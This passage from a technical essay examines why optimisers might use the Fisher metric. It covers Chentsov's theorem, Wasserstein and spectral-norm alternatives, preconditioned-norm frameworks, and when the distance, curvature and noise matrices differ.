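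A more useful restriction is to fix the metric from the model and the inputs alone, so that changing the training labels would change the gradient but not the metric. The Fisher matrix and the average of JᵀJ meet this condition. The Gauss-Newton matrix meets it when S, the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, does not depend on the label. The Hessian generally fails it, as do the empirical Fisher and the matrices in AdaGrad, Adam and Shampoo, because they all depend on the training errors.

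This restriction makes the principle nontrivial, but the principle then covers far fewer methods. The metric now has the form E_data[JᵀAJ], where A depends only on the model's outputs but is otherwise unspecified.

### Chentsov's theorem

A theorem by Nikolai Chentsov gives the best-known reason to choose the Fisher metric. Mishra, Kumar and Wong (2023), in *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist*, explain it through the effect of summarising data. Replacing each outcome by a summary of it cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so it cannot increase the Fisher matrix in any direction either. If the summary is sufficient, which means it keeps all the information about θ, the Fisher matrix stays the same. The theorem states that the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric, up to a constant factor, that every sufficient summary leaves unchanged.

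For example, if we toss a coin twice, the number of heads is a sufficient summary because the order of the tosses contains no information about the coin's bias. The table compares two metrics for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Each entry is the squared length of a unit change in the bias.

| Metric | From the full sequence | From the number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 22.2 | 22.2 |
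| Squared difference between the probabilities | 4.56 | 5.84 |

The theorem does not depend on choosing KL divergence in advance. Other smooth divergences built from the ratio of two probabilities, such as the Rényi divergences, also reduce to the Fisher metric for small changes, up to a constant factor. Mishra and colleagues caution that the precise statement and proof are delicate when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

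Chentsov's theorem explains why F is a natural measure of statistical difference, but it involves no loss function or training algorithm, so it cannot show that F gives faster training. It also treats outcomes as labels and ignores the distances between them, which matter in some problems.

### L2 and Wasserstein distances

Mishra and colleagues give an example in which KL divergence seems to measure the wrong thing. Two Gaussians have standard deviation ε, and their means are √ε apart. As ε shrinks, both distributions concentrate at zero, but the KL divergence between them, 1/(2ε), grows without limit. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and here it is √ε. With ε = 0.01, the KL divergence is 50 nats and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

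If a model outputs the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference between the means, and the resulting metric is the average of JᵀJ. The Fisher metric also divides by the variance. The Wasserstein distance doesn't satisfy Chentsov's condition because it depends on the distances between outcomes. For example, recording each outcome as its logarithm changes those distances but keeps all the information. This dependence would be a defect if the outcomes were arbitrary codes, but it can be an advantage if they are positions or temperatures.

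The choice between Fisher and L2 distance is also open for classifiers. Grosse writes that the Fisher matrix "shouldn't automatically be preferred" to other metrics, mentions arguments for Euclidean distance between logits, and noted in 2021 that nobody had compared the two directly. The MNIST experiment by Best McKay and colleagues has since compared Fisher and L2 distance. L2 did better, possibly because the Fisher method had no damping.

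Their regression experiment reveals a bigger problem for the principle. The quartic loss ¼r⁴ is the log-loss of a model whose errors have a density proportional to exp(−¼r⁴). This density has the same shape for every prediction, so its Fisher matrix with respect to the prediction is constant. The natural gradient for this model is therefore the Jacobian-only method, up to a constant factor in the step size. Full Gauss-Newton did far better in that experiment, but its matrix violates the function-space restriction because it weights each example by 3r², which depends on the label.

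What counts as an output is also partly a choice. The optimiser Sven, by Bright-Thonney and colleagues, can try to bring any positive power of each example's loss to zero, and the choice of power made little difference in their tests. The algebra suggests a reason. If the parameters can change every loss in the batch independently, every power requires the same relative changes in the losses, so the choice of power only rescales the step. (Bright-Thonney and colleagues say the power cancels in the opposite case, where there are fewer parameters than examples.) When the losses can be changed independently, many steps achieve the required changes, and Sven uses parameter distance to choose among them, taking the shortest step in θ.

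### Steepest descent under operator norms

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, extend steepest descent to distances that don't come from a matrix. For any norm, the step that minimises

gᵀd + (λ/2)‖d‖²

points in the direction of the unit-length vector that lowers the linear approximation of the loss the most. The constant λ and the size of the gradient set its length.

Adam without its running averages moves every parameter by the same amount, opposite in sign to its gradient. This is steepest descent when a step's length is its largest absolute entry. Without averaging, Muon and Shampoo with p = ¼ both take the step −ηUVᵀ. This is steepest descent when a step's length is the largest spectral norm (largest singular value) of any layer's change. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) treats this maximum over layers as a single, architecture-dependent norm on the whole parameter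 vector.

The spectral norm measures a change in a function. If a step changes a layer's weights by D, the layer's output on an input x changes by Dx, and the length of Dx is at most the spectral norm of D times the length of x. The norm therefore describes the worst case over all inputs of a given length, while F describes an average over the inputs in the data.

Bernstein and Newhouse use this to bound the loss of a linear model with squared error. Let the model have d_in inputs and d_out outputs, and scale each input to have length √d_in. If the loss averages the squared error over the outputs, then

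L(W + D) ≤ L(W) + ⟨∇L, D⟩ + ½ (d_in/d_out) ‖D‖²,

where ⟨∇L, D⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖D‖ is the spectral norm. Minimising the right-hand side gives the spectral-norm step. An upper bound of this kind is what the geometric argument for the natural gradient lacked, since it connects distance with the behaviour of the loss.

For this model, however, the Fisher metric gives the quadratic term exactly, up to a constant factor, while the spectral-norm bound can overestimate it. Suppose the inputs are white and the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The bound is exact if D is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which is the kind of step Muon is designed to produce. If D has rank one, the bound's last term is 1,000 times too large.

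The spectral-norm step also fails the reparameterisation test, because changing the units of a layer's inputs or outputs affects it, although rotating them does not. Bernstein and Newhouse's account depends on scale because it assumes that a typical activation has size about one. They recommend a different norm for embedding layers, whose inputs have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They call the norms that Adam and Shampoo imply "somewhat arbitrary" and argue that designers should match each layer's norm to its role.

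This account leaves out the running averages, whose precise role Bernstein and Newhouse call an open problem. The earlier comparisons of Shampoo with Muon, and of optimisers with and without variance adaptation, suggest that the omission is serious.

Veprikov, Bolatov and colleagues (2025), in *Preconditioned Norms*, bring stored statistics back in. They measure a change D by ‖P D R‖, where P and R are preconditioning matrices and the norm can be any matrix norm. For a gradient Γ, the steepest step is the negative of

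P⁻¹ · base(P⁻ᵀ Γ R⁻ᵀ) · R⁻¹,

where base is the rule for the chosen norm, such as replacing a matrix by its UVᵀ. The outer factors are the conversion back to the original parameters that gradient whitening leaves out. With suitable choices, and with entry-by-entry scaling as a second option, the framework covers SGD, Adam, Muon, SOAP and others.

Veprikov and colleagues also derive conditions for invariance and find that removing the square root restores invariance to rescaling. Their optimiser MuAdam-SANIA combines this invariance with Muon's spectral norm. In tests that included language-model fine-tuning, their new methods were competitive with existing optimisers and sometimes better. Such a broad framework can suggest new optimisers, but it includes both methods that pass the reparameterisation test and methods that fail it, so it does not support the function-space principle in particular.

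### Comparing the four arguments

The table separates the two regret results and the two meanings of whitening, because they lead to different steps. In the table, "power" means the exponent of the matrix that multiplies the gradient.

| Argument | Matrix | Power | Premises | Guarantee | Effect of a linear change of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data efficiency | exact F | −1 | correct model, log-loss, convergence to the optimum | error covariance F⁻¹/k in the long run | none |
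| Faster optimisation | G, often equal to F | −1 | the matrix matches the loss's curvature over the whole step | convergence at a rate independent of the condition number | none |
| Regret, convex losses | sum of past gradient products | −½ | convex losses, bounded parameters | regret of order √T | changes the path, except for rotations |
| Regret, exp-concave losses | sum of past gradient products | −1 | exp-concave losses, bounded parameters and gradients | regret of order n log T | none, apart from the starting matrix and the limits on θ |
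| Whitened parameters | F | −1 | F nearly constant over a step | small steps of equal length change the predictions equally | none |
| Whitened gradient | gradient covariance or second moment | −½ | a reliable estimate of the matrix | equal gradient variance in every direction, but no general gain in speed | changes the path, except for rotations |

The function-space principle fits the invariance of the full inverse best, but the guarantees depend on premises that no measure of distance supplies. Convexity, for instance, can change with the choice of parameters. In the earlier example with m = e^γ, the loss is convex in m but not in γ. A regret bound that requires convexity in the parameters therefore cannot follow from a principle that doesn't depend on that choice. Data efficiency doesn't require a special metric, since averaged SGD achieves the same long-run rate with ordinary Euclidean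 steps.

### When distance, curvature and noise differ

The information identity makes the matrices for distance, curvature and noise equal at the true parameters of a correct model with log-loss. With a different loss, they can differ even if the model is correct. Suppose a yes/no classifier outputs the log-odds of "yes", and we train it on the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The table gives the three quantities at the optimum for two values of the true probability.

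| Probability of "yes" | Fisher matrix | Hessian | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.00020 | 0.0000039 |

The data-efficiency argument is the first to fail here. At a probability of 0.99, the loss's curvature is only 2% of the Fisher information F, so under Amari's 1/k schedule about 75% of a small starting error remains after a million observations. The speed argument is weaker but still holds. If each of the two cases has its own parameter and the cases are equally common, the condition number is about 640 for gradient descent and 25 for the natural gradient. The regret argument doesn't require log-loss, but this loss is not convex in the log-odds, so the parameters would have to be the probabilities instead.

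If the loss is log-loss but the model is wrong, the consequences depend on which equality fails. Suppose a model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 and the data have variance 4. The Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H are both 1, but the gradient variance is 4. The natural gradient with step size 1/k still matches batch learning, as it does whenever H = F. If the gradient variance replaces F, each step is a quarter as long, and about 8% of the initial error remains after 10,000 observations. The regret bounds hold whether or not the model is correct.

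The efficiency theorem gives no guarantee far from the optimum, because it describes only the long run. There, the speed argument depends on whether the Gauss-Newton approximation stays accurate over the length of a step. The regret bounds apply at any distance from the optimum, as long as the losses are convex. F correctly measures small changes in the predictions in all these cases, but that alone doesn't determine how long a step should be or how much it will reduce the loss.
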